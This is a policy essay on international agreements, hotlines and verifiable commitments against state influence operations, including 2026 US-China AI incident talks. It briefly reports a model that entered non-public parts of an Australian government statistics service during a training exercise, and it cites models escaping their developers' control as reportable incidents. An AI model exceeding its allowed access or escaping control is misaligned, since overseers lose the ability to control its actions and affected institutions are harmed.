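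The United Nations' list of parties to the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* shows that the Soviet Union joined only in 1983, when it was jamming Western stations and accusing them of subversion. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Mongolia followed. An East German cabinet paper recommending membership noted that the country would not have to change its laws. France, Australia and Britain withdrew in 1984 and 1985. France said its new broadcasting law was incompatible with the treaty, but the timing suggests that these governments also disliked sharing a treaty that Moscow could cite against their radio stations.

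The international lawyer Talita Dias points out in *Options for a Peace Settlement for Ukraine* that the convention still binds Russia. Estonia and Latvia are also parties. Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the fake Talarico video, has also run a campaign against the Baltic states, so either country could in theory accuse Russia of failing to stop it. It would have to argue that a radio treaty covers social media, an argument some lawyers accept. But Russia inherited a Soviet reservation that lets it refuse arbitration or a court hearing.

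### The right of correction, 1953

After the Second World War, diplomats at the UN tried to avoid arguments about truth. In the preamble to the *Convention on the International Right of Correction*, they conceded that it was not "at present practicable" to check the accuracy of news reports internationally, and they gave governments a right of reply instead. If a member government thinks a foreign news agency's dispatch is false or distorted, it can send its own version to any member state where the dispatch appeared. That state must pass the reply to news organisations within five days, whatever it thinks of the facts, but editors are free to ignore it. If the state fails to do so, the UN Secretary-General publicises the reply.

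The correction procedure in the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the International Right of Correction* (1952) has advantages for free speech. Nobody has to prove who sponsored the report, and no official can punish a journalist. Compliance is also easy to check, because a government either passes on the reply or doesn't. Even so, the General Assembly adopted the convention by only 25 votes to 22, with 10 abstentions. It took until 1962 to come into force, attracted fewer than 20 parties, and has apparently never helped anyone.

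It would not have helped Talarico, because an account on X is not a news agency.

### The Helsinki Final Act, 1975

In August 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement that is not legally binding. Its sixth principle rules out any intervention, "direct or indirect, individual or collective", in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction. The signatories also promised to refrain from political or economic coercion and from supporting subversion aimed at violently overthrowing a government. They set up no inspections, but agreed to hold follow-up meetings at which governments could criticise each other's records.

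Those meetings produced much criticism but little agreement about what interference meant. Soviet police arrested Yuri Orlov, a physicist who had founded a group in Moscow to monitor compliance with the agreement. When Western delegates raised such cases, Soviet delegates called this interference in their country's internal affairs. Western governments answered that Moscow had accepted human rights commitments in the same document.

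Meanwhile, the Soviet Union ran a large covert campaign in Europe against the neutron bomb, an American weapon designed to kill mainly through radiation. Kerr writes in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* that Soviet operators used media outlets and front organisations to mobilise protests, and that the campaign changed US decisions about the weapon. Many protesters had their own reasons to oppose the bomb, so it is uncertain how much the Soviet campaign contributed. Moscow could claim that it had respected the sixth principle because it had coerced nobody.

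### How the AIDS story began

In 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist. According to the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, the letter claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS during biological weapons research at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It added that similar American experiments in Pakistan might spread the disease to India.

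The historian Douglas Selvage, interviewed in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, explains that some gay Americans suspected their government of making the AIDS virus before the KGB, the Soviet security service, took up the accusation. The KGB added a location and spread the story abroad. In September 1985 it told Bulgarian intelligence that it wanted foreigners to believe the virus had escaped from secret American weapons research.

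East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, helped with a pamphlet by a retired biologist, Jakob Segal, and his wife, Lilli. By its own account, the Stasi copied the pamphlet and distributed it at a 1986 summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe. Many African journalists welcomed it because Western scientists were then arguing, correctly, that the AIDS virus had come from Africa, which the journalists heard as blame.

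Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, report that the Soviet story that the United States created the AIDS virus reached more than 80 countries in 30 languages in 1987. That March, the CBS Evening News mentioned the accusation without any American reply. The Soviet Union and East Germany had both joined the 1936 convention on broadcasting by then, but it covered only broadcasts, and the United States was not a party.

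### How Washington pushed back

The United States responded through the Active Measures Working Group, named after the KGB's term for covert influence. The group began in 1981 and brought together officials from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the US Information Agency. Fewer than 20 people worked on its reports, all part-time. They chose cases they could prove with unclassified or declassified evidence, published the evidence, and took it to journalists and embassies in Africa and Asia.

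Exposure alone did not stop Soviet forgeries. The group found 4 in 1980 and 12 in 1983, though it may have become better at spotting them. In response to the AIDS story, the United States also refused to cooperate with Soviet scientists on AIDS research while the story continued. It did not make nuclear arms control conditional on ending the story, but American diplomats increasingly treated disinformation as an obstacle to better relations.

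In August 1987 the group published a report that rebutted the AIDS story in detail. That October Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev brought a heavily marked copy to a meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz and complained that it was "nourishing hatred" of his country. Shultz had not read the report, but he refused to apologise and called the story "bum dope". East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) dates the meeting to 23 October. A week later Moscow promised to disavow the story, and in November Soviet scientists rejected it in official media.

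The two governments then set up a way to complain to each other. In September 1988 Charles Wick, head of the US Information Agency, and Valentin Falin, head of the Soviet news agency Novosti, agreed that their staffs would meet to discuss disputed stories. By November they had added a fax link for urgent complaints. Neither side had to accept the other's version, but Soviet officials preferred handling complaints privately to reading about them in American reports.

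### How far the campaign subsided

The Soviet state press largely dropped the AIDS story, but the KGB continued to spread disinformation. Other false stories, including one that Americans bought Latin American children for their organs, kept circulating. The Stasi claimed that it had secretly helped pay for a documentary featuring the Segals, which West German television showed in 1989 and Britain's Channel Four in 1990. The film's creators deny any Stasi involvement.

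People also went on believing the story. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999, and his health minister accepted several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the one about Fort Detrick. Selvage cites an estimate that the resulting delay in treatment contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. Mbeki had other sources for his views, so nobody can say how many of those deaths the KGB helped to cause.

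It is also unclear how much credit the working group deserves. Schoen and Lamb think its reports hastened Gorbachev's decision, but accept that he might have reached it anyway. Their study came from a US military university and drew heavily on interviews with the group's former members, and researchers have never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive. Gorbachev was already trying to improve relations with Washington, and the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. The evidence best supports the modest conclusion that the group made one lie embarrassing to Gorbachev when he had more to gain from better relations with Washington.

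### The pledge on commercial hacking, 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through hacking to give its own companies an advantage. The pledge still allowed ordinary espionage, so it would not have covered Chinese hackers' recent theft of more than 20 million people's personnel records from the US government. The two sides agreed to hold regular ministerial talks and open a hotline for complaints, but did not agree to inspections. In practice, American intelligence agencies and the security firms that companies hire to investigate break-ins checked compliance.

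Xi had reasons to agree. In May 2014 US prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In the weeks before Xi's state visit, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms that had profited from such hacking.

In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye published the best-known count, which covered 262 break-ins by 72 groups it believed were based in China. The monthly number fell from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But in October 2015 CrowdStrike, a rival firm, said hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the pledge. The first attempt came the day after the announcement.

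FireEye's own figures show break-ins falling from mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, which weakens the case that the pledge caused the decline. The indictments may have started it. Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which would have made it harder for soldiers to hack companies for private clients. The work may also have moved to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to catch. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so the fall may partly reflect better concealment. The pledge probably reinforced a decline that other pressures had started.

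The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of technology companies. China denied it. By then the Trump administration had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, so Beijing had less to gain from restraint.

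### Russia's offers, 2017 to 2020

In July 2017, after US intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential race, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov brought American diplomats a draft agreement under which neither country would meddle in the other's domestic politics. BuzzFeed News revealed the talks that December and reported that the Americans had turned the proposal down. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later suggested an exchange of letters like the one in 1933.

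Vladimir Putin renewed the offer on 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before the US presidential election. He proposed regular talks on information security, an agreement to prevent incidents online, and mutual guarantees of non-interference, including in elections. John Demers, the senior Justice Department official for national security, dismissed the proposal in October as "dishonest rhetoric and cynical and cheap propaganda" while announcing charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyber attacks.

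American officials had good reason to distrust Moscow's offer. The Kremlin proposed to stop interfering while denying that it had interfered in 2016. In March 2021 US intelligence agencies reported that Putin had authorised influence operations against Joe Biden during the 2020 campaign, when Moscow made the offer.

Washington also feared having to give up some of its own activities abroad. Russian officials regarded American grants to election monitors and civic groups in Russia as interference, and a broad guarantee would have strengthened that complaint. This worry predated the dispute over 2016. The Berkman Klein Center's *Information Warfare Arms Control* summarises a 2006 US Air Force study in which Maxie Thom warned that a treaty on information warfare might make some American diplomatic campaigns illegal and help governments control the information their citizens receive.

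These objections justified rejecting Putin's text, but Washington could have answered with a narrower one, such as a ban on government agents posing as the other country's voters. Russia might well have refused or cheated, but a refusal would at least have made it harder for Moscow to present itself as the side that wanted an agreement.

### Would covert AI operations allow the same success?

In the cases that went better, the forbidden act was narrow, the accuser could show evidence, and the accused had something else it wanted to protect.

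| Case | Forbidden or disputed act | Evidence | What the accused could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 letters | Almost any harmful act | Public speeches | Little after recognition | Breach without serious penalty |
| 1936 convention | False or inciting broadcasts | Anyone could listen | Very little | No known use |
| 1953 convention | Failing to pass on a reply | Easy to see | Very little | No known use |
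| Helsinki, 1975 | Intervention and coercion | Available, but meaning disputed | Standing and trade | Each side accused the other |
| AIDS story, 1987 | One false story | Soviet newspapers | Research cooperation, better relations | Story mostly dropped |
| US-China pledge, 2015 | Hacking for commercial gain | Traces in company networks | Sanctions, a successful visit | Fewer detected thefts, then a relapse |

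The 1953 convention imposed a narrow duty and the evidence was easy to get, but it still failed, so what the accused stands to lose may matter most. Six cases are too few to prove this, and in the two more successful cases several things changed at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

AI makes it less useful to object to a single story. The AIDS story took years to spread, so persuading Moscow to drop it was a real gain. The operators behind the Talarico video could abandon that accusation and have a new one ready the same day. A useful rule would have to cover a method, such as impersonating a real person, rather than a single story. Kerr notes that only great powers could run such large covert campaigns during the Cold War. Cheaper tools now put them within reach of more governments, so there are more parties to bargain with.

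Evidence is now harder to present, though not always harder to find. Soviet state newspapers ran the AIDS story, so an American diplomat could hold up a copy. Today most of the active channels that the EU's diplomatic service tracks have no open link to a government. OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed some operations from the prompts that operators typed, a kind of record the KGB never left with an American company. Operators who run downloaded models don't leave that record. Somebody also has to present the evidence to the other government. The working group's reports cost a few thousand dollars each, so money does not explain why Washington closed the offices that did similar work before the 2026 midterms.

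The accused countries differ in what they could lose. Russia has lived under heavy Western sanctions since 2022, and its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States has expired. Western governments could offer to lift sanctions, but they will probably want concessions over Ukraine in return. China sells far more to the countries it targets, so it has more to lose and is the likelier partner for a limited bargain. The relapse after 2015 suggests such a bargain would last only as long as Beijing had something to gain from it.

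The United States also gave up very little in the two better cases. American officials said they did not steal trade secrets for private companies. Herbert Romerstein, a member of the working group, said he had never seen the CIA forge documents to discredit Soviet leaders. Selvage thinks Western democracies did spread disinformation during the Cold War, though less than the Soviet bloc. A ban on covert impersonation would require Washington to give up more, since the Pentagon used that tactic in its vaccine campaign in the Philippines.

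## What can hotlines and other confidence-building measures do?

Hotlines and other confidence-building measures help rival governments avoid fighting over an accident or a misunderstanding. They depend on both sides wanting the truth known, and the sponsor of an influence operation wants to hide it. A hotline can therefore do little to stop such an operation, but it can help when a fake order or speech spreads in a crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December neither had published a definition of an incident.

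### The agreement on incidents at sea

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two navies followed each other constantly, and captains sometimes steered at each other to see who would turn away first. Either government could have mistaken one of these accidents for an attack.

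The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in Moscow in May 1972. It changed how captains had to behave near one another without reducing the size of either fleet. They had to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres and stop practising attacks on each other's ships. Pilots could no longer perform aerobatics over those ships. Each government also had to give three to five days' notice of actions on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft.

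When something went wrong, the US Navy informed the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy informed the American attaché in Moscow. Officers from both navies met once a year to review the incidents. These meetings were private and involved sailors who understood the problem, so neither side had to win an argument in public.

Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, and the final text has none. Under a 500-metre limit, a captain could have sailed at 501 metres all day without breaking the rule. The ban on simulated attacks governs conduct, so a captain breaks it by aiming weapons at a ship even if nobody is hurt.

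Sean Lynn-Jones, an American political scientist, concluded in 1985 that serious incidents had become much rarer and called the agreement a quiet success. The wider improvement in relations in the early 1970s probably contributed, but the navies kept meeting after that improvement ended.

The agreement was much less useful against deliberate acts. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed. Better signalling would not have prevented the collisions, because the Soviet captains meant to hit the American ships. The dispute ended in 1989, when the two governments agreed on what the law of passage allowed.

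### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

John Warner, who had signed the 1972 agreement as navy secretary, later became a senator and, with Senator Sam Nunn, promoted the idea of permanent offices to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create them, and they opened the next year in the State Department in Washington and the Defence Ministry in Moscow.

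The work is routine by design. Before a long-range missile test, an officer in one capital sends the other capital a notice in an agreed format, giving the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. Staff there translate it and pass it on. If all goes well, a radar operator who sees the missile rise already knows what it is, and nothing further happens.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow proved useful for much more than reporting missile tests. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. The centers were never meant for bargaining in an emergency. Leaders had the hotline for that, which the two countries set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

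In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for cyber incidents as well. They also set up a telephone line between the White House official in charge of cybersecurity and a counterpart on Russia's Security Council. On 31 October 2016, a week before the US presidential election, Washington used the centers to warn Moscow about hacking aimed at election systems. American officials told reporters that it was the first such message about a major cyber incident and that the Russian reply was noncommittal.

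The warning may have discouraged Russia from tampering with the voting, but nobody outside Moscow can know. It did not end the influence operation, and the Internet Research Agency's troll accounts kept posting after the election. The 2016 message shows that a victim can use a hotline to name the conduct and threaten consequences, but the accused government can deny the accusation.

### The cyber versions

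The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States but not China. They adopted eleven confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and five more in 2016. All sixteen are voluntary. Governments agree to share their views of the threats, consult one another when an incident could cause tension, and protect the communication lines they use for this. One measure asks each government to publish its own definitions of key terms, so diplomats can see how "information security" and "cybersecurity" differ without first agreeing on a definition of either.

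Each government also names contact points, whom others can reach during an incident. The OSCE's staff check these contacts by sending test messages and recording who answers. Nearly every member has named someone, and people do respond. There is far less public evidence that the network has calmed a real dispute, partly because governments keep such exchanges confidential. It did not restrain Russia, which belonged to the network throughout its cyber attacks on Ukraine.

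The UN opened a worldwide version, the points-of-contact directory, in May 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical specialist, and the UN's disarmament office keeps the list and tests it about twice a year. More than 100 governments joined within roughly a year. The office has also run an exercise in which contacts handled a simulated incident. Governments don't have to act on requests they receive through the directory. The public record consists mostly of tests and exercises, so the directory's value in an emergency is still unproven.

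Neither system was designed to deal with propaganda. A government could use its diplomatic contact to complain about a disinformation campaign, since both organisations use the broad phrase "security of and in the use of" information technology. The technical contact would have little to contribute, because these specialists remove malware and repair networks, and the people behind the fake video of James Talarico did not infect any computers.

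### Proposals for military AI

In January 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published *AI and International Stability* at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They worried that armed forces would rush untested AI into service and that autonomous machines would act in ways neither side intended or understood. Their list of possible measures includes:

- talks between officers and between academics about military AI;
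- public information about how each country tests its systems;
- visible markings on autonomous vehicles;
- areas that autonomous systems may not enter;
- an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval one;
- a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

The proposed incident agreement would deal with a problem that sailors didn't have, because an uncrewed boat that turns sharply may have nobody aboard for another captain to signal or radio. Governments would need to decide in advance how such machines should operate near each other and whom to call when one breaks those rules.

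UNIDIR published two studies on the subject by Ioana Puscas. The first, in 2023, divided the dangers of AI into technical risks, such as failures and security flaws, and risks to relations between states, namely miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. The second, in 2024, examined what kinds of confidence-building measures many governments could adopt together.

None of these proposals includes a measure designed for influence operations. Horowitz and Scharre wrote about weapons and military decisions. UNIDIR's miscalculation category could include a deepfake that misleads a commander, but not the ordinary use of false information on voters.

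### What Washington and Beijing agreed

One idea on the CNAS list became policy in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their brief political statement included no means of verification. The two governments had held their first talks on AI in Geneva that May but did not make them regular.

The current effort began when Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) describes AI talks as a significant outcome of that summit, and five people familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the talks would take place in September. Washington wanted them to cover monitoring of AI-directed cyber attacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

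When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the subject went to officials who mostly negotiate tariffs.

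Trump and Xi approved the arrangement during the visit, which ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side. Both provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House version uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and includes a commitment to another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version uses "AI" and gives the date as "in November 2026". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives no more detail.

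*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese social media commentary reprinted by Wallstreetcn, explains why the texts had so little detail. A person involved on the Chinese side told the commentator that time had been short and that the two countries would leave specifics for November. They would have to decide what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that fails to report. The commentator's examples of reportable incidents are models that escape their developers' control. The commentary mentions deepfakes as a danger to public trust, but in a separate section on involving more countries in AI governance.

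China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the agreement more broadly, saying the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That phrase could cover covert propaganda, but neither government has said that it does.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expects the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, and describes the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

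The governments had still not published the basic terms. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had noted in September that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

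Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for more coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but doesn't mention military operations.

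No public record shows that the promised November round took place. The Chinese account and Bessent's remarks after the summit mention neither a dialogue round nor the channel. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the summit as the round. By early December, neither government had announced a result, and nobody had shown that the channel was working.

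Abiri also argues that notification works only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Why the author of an operation won't call

The channel seems best suited to accidents like one OpenAI disclosed, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training exercise in June 2026. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might suspect the US military. Washington would have a strong reason to call at once, because admitting the accident would be less dangerous than leaving Beijing to suspect the military.

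An influence operation gives its sponsor no such reason. The table compares who would want to use a hotline in different cases.

| Event | Did its author intend it? | Who has a reason to call? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile test | Yes | The country testing, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack |
| A collision between warships | Usually not | Both countries |
| A model breaks into a foreign network by accident | No | The model's home country, though the call exposes a failure |
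| Covert sabotage of a power grid | Yes | Only the victim |
| A covert campaign of fake videos | Yes | Only the victim, if it knows whom to call |
| A third party fakes a leader's speech | Yes | The leader in the fake |

China says it opposes disinformation, so it can't report the China-backed efforts in the 2026 midterms as an incident. The United States would have faced the same problem in 2020, when its soldiers were posing as Filipinos to discredit Chinese vaccines.

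The word "incident" also brings back the problem of thresholds. Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents, so somebody has to decide how serious an event must be. A fake video with a few thousand views would probably not qualify, and neither would a hundred more like it. A sponsor can therefore stay below the threshold by keeping each operation small, just as it can under an agreement triggered by attacks.

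A reporting deadline would also be hard to apply, because governments would need to know when an incident began, and a campaign like the one against Talarico has no clear starting date. The start of a network break-in can also be unclear, but the victim's logs usually help investigators narrow it down.

Lowering the threshold for using a hotline would be safer than lowering the threshold for a right to use force, because a mistaken call causes little more than embarrassment. Governments could therefore use a hotline to discuss small events. But if they called every day about rumours, officials would soon stop answering, and the sponsor of a real operation would still deny responsibility.

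A government could also abuse a hotline by falsely claiming that a model had malfunctioned when its AI agents were caught running fake accounts abroad. The victim would then have to show that the operation was deliberate, as well as who sponsored it. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring notices to include technical evidence, such as a record of what the model had done. But a developer might refuse to release the evidence, and a dishonest government could forge it.

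### When a call would help

A hotline is more useful when a fake threatens both governments. In December 2016 a false online story claimed that an Israeli defence minister had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry tweeted that the threat was fictitious. Because the two countries have no diplomatic relations, they had to use Twitter in place of a hotline.

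AI has made such fakes easier to produce. In March 2022 hackers put a deepfake on a Ukrainian news site in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. He quickly published a real video to rebut it. In June 2023 radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a fake address by Putin declaring martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin blamed hackers. Neither fake did much harm, either because it was poorly made or because it was quickly denied.

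A more convincing fake during a crisis could be much more dangerous. Suppose American and Chinese ships are facing each other near Taiwan, and a recording spreads in which the US president seems to order a strike. Chinese commanders may have only minutes to decide whether to move first. A televised denial would compete with copies of the recording, and the commanders might think it was fake too. A message over a line that both militaries already use would come from a source they could check. Both governments would want that message to get through, whoever had made the recording.

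Beijing might still doubt the message, because a government planning an attack would also deny it. The denial would be more believable if Chinese satellites and radar showed no unusual movement. The line would also need protection against impersonation. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact several foreign ministers. An encrypted text link, like the one between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, is harder to fake than a telephone call.

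The AI channel may be the wrong place for this message, because trade officials, who don't command ships, have handled the talks. At the September summit the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That military channel would be more useful against a fake military order if its staff included experts who could quickly examine a suspicious recording.

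### Will anyone answer?

Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has a poor record. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador, a retired admiral who knew Chinese commanders personally, could not reach a senior official by telephone for hours.

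The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but it does not ensure that both sides will talk. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who declined. The Chinese ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. That year the Pentagon said Beijing had refused or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior-level talks since 2021.

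Beijing has reasons not to answer hotline calls. Chinese officials have long argued that a safety mechanism encourages American ships and aircraft to patrol near China's coast, much as a seat belt may encourage a driver to speed. Refusing a call is also an easy way to protest. And an officer who answers may lack the authority to say anything until the leadership has decided what happened.

Supporters of hotlines reply that officials learn to use them through routine. Operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so they knew that the equipment worked and that someone was at the other end. The two navies met every year under the 1972 agreement, even when little had happened. On this view, Washington and Beijing should exchange frequent, unimportant messages about AI before they try to use a hotline in an emergency.

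The Chinese record weakens this argument but does not refute it. The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998, and their officers had been meeting under it for years when the 2001 calls went unanswered. Despite this habit of meeting, Beijing cancelled the consultations and other military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Missile launch notices between Washington and Moscow have lasted longer. They continued after Russia suspended New START, probably because a government that tests a missile without warning endangers itself.

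An AI channel would therefore be more durable if it carried routine notices that protect the sender, such as a warning that a model had escaped its developers' control, and if staff on both sides tested it often. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability more durable. By then, the trade officials who held the first AI dialogue had completed eight rounds of consultations, so they were already somewhat used to meeting. But the trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027, and if the tariff dispute resumes, Beijing or Washington could suspend the AI talks along with the trade talks.

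## Which commitments on AI influence operations could be verified?

States could verify a few narrow commitments. The easiest to check are promises to do something, such as signing official messages, because a state that keeps the promise produces evidence anyone can inspect. Promises not to do something are harder, because the victim has to discover the breach and then trace it to a government. Nobody could verify a general ban on disinformation, which would also threaten honest speech.

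### Five tests

A commitment on influence operations is worth negotiating if it does well on most of these tests:

1. Outsiders can observe whether a state is keeping it.
2. If somebody breaks it, investigators can attribute the breach to a state.
3. It forbids or requires an act whatever the effect, so nobody has to count lost votes.
4. It leaves lawful speech alone, including slanted, rude or anonymous speech by private citizens.
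5. Rival states have a reason to accept it.

The tests aren't equally important. A rule that fails the speech test can do harm even if it otherwise works, because a government can use it against its own critics. Attribution matters less when the rule requires the signing state to do something. The ratings below are rough judgements, and a negotiator could dispute several of them.

| Commitment | Observable? | Attributable? | Applies whatever the effect? | Spares lawful speech? | Would rivals accept it? |
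|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with voting systems and results | Often, from logs and recounts | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| No faked orders or speeches by leaders and commanders in a crisis | Yes, the person shown can deny it | With difficulty | Yes | Yes, with room for parody | Good chance |
| Signed official messages | Yes, anyone can check | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Good chance |
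| Labels on content a state pays for abroad | Only if the payment comes to light | With difficulty | Yes | Mostly | Unlikely |
| A channel for complaint and correction | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, if editors stay free | Probably |
| Shared evidence from AI companies and platforms | Partly | It helps to attribute other breaches | Yes | Depends on who receives it | Allies yes, rivals no |
| General ban on disinformation | The posts are visible, but their falsity is often in dispute | Rarely | Usually not | No | Only on each side's own terms |

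### How investigators trace an operation

Investigators usually start with accounts. In August 2026, false stories about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania spread on X. DFRLab connected them to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the Talarico video, because accounts from its earlier campaigns had posted the stories first or helped spread them. The accounts also copied the websites and logos of respectable news outlets, as Storm-1516 often does. This evidence is suggestive, but another group could buy the same accounts or imitate the method.

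Servers are harder to imitate because a fake news site needs a domain name and a hosting company, and operators who run dozens of sites tend to reuse suppliers. According to DFRLab, Storm-1516's web infrastructure has ties to people and organisations from Project Lakhta, a disinformation operation led by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was also behind the Internet Research Agency.

Payment records can show who ordered an influence operation. Researchers rarely see these records, but police can demand them and seize equipment. EEAS cites Operation SIMCARTEL, in which European police arrested seven people in 2025 and broke up a network responsible for 49 million fake accounts. EEAS does not tie that network to a government, but an influence operation can buy accounts from the same sort of supplier.

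Leaks sometimes provide evidence that police can't get. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, an article in the newsletter gnidaproject, examines files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor. In one chat, Sofiya Zakharova of Russia's Presidential Administration shared reports on two smear campaigns, one claiming that Armenia's prime minister owned a mansion in Marseille and the other accusing Volodymyr Zelensky of corruption. Researchers had already attributed both to Storm-1516. If the files are genuine, they connect the operation to the president's staff. But leaked files can contain forgeries, and the newsletter only infers that Zakharova's correspondent, who used the name Edward Bernays, had links to Russian military intelligence.

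AI companies can also find evidence in the prompts that operators type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. One idea was to send Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report named a hashtag, and OpenAI's investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, in posts that began in late October.

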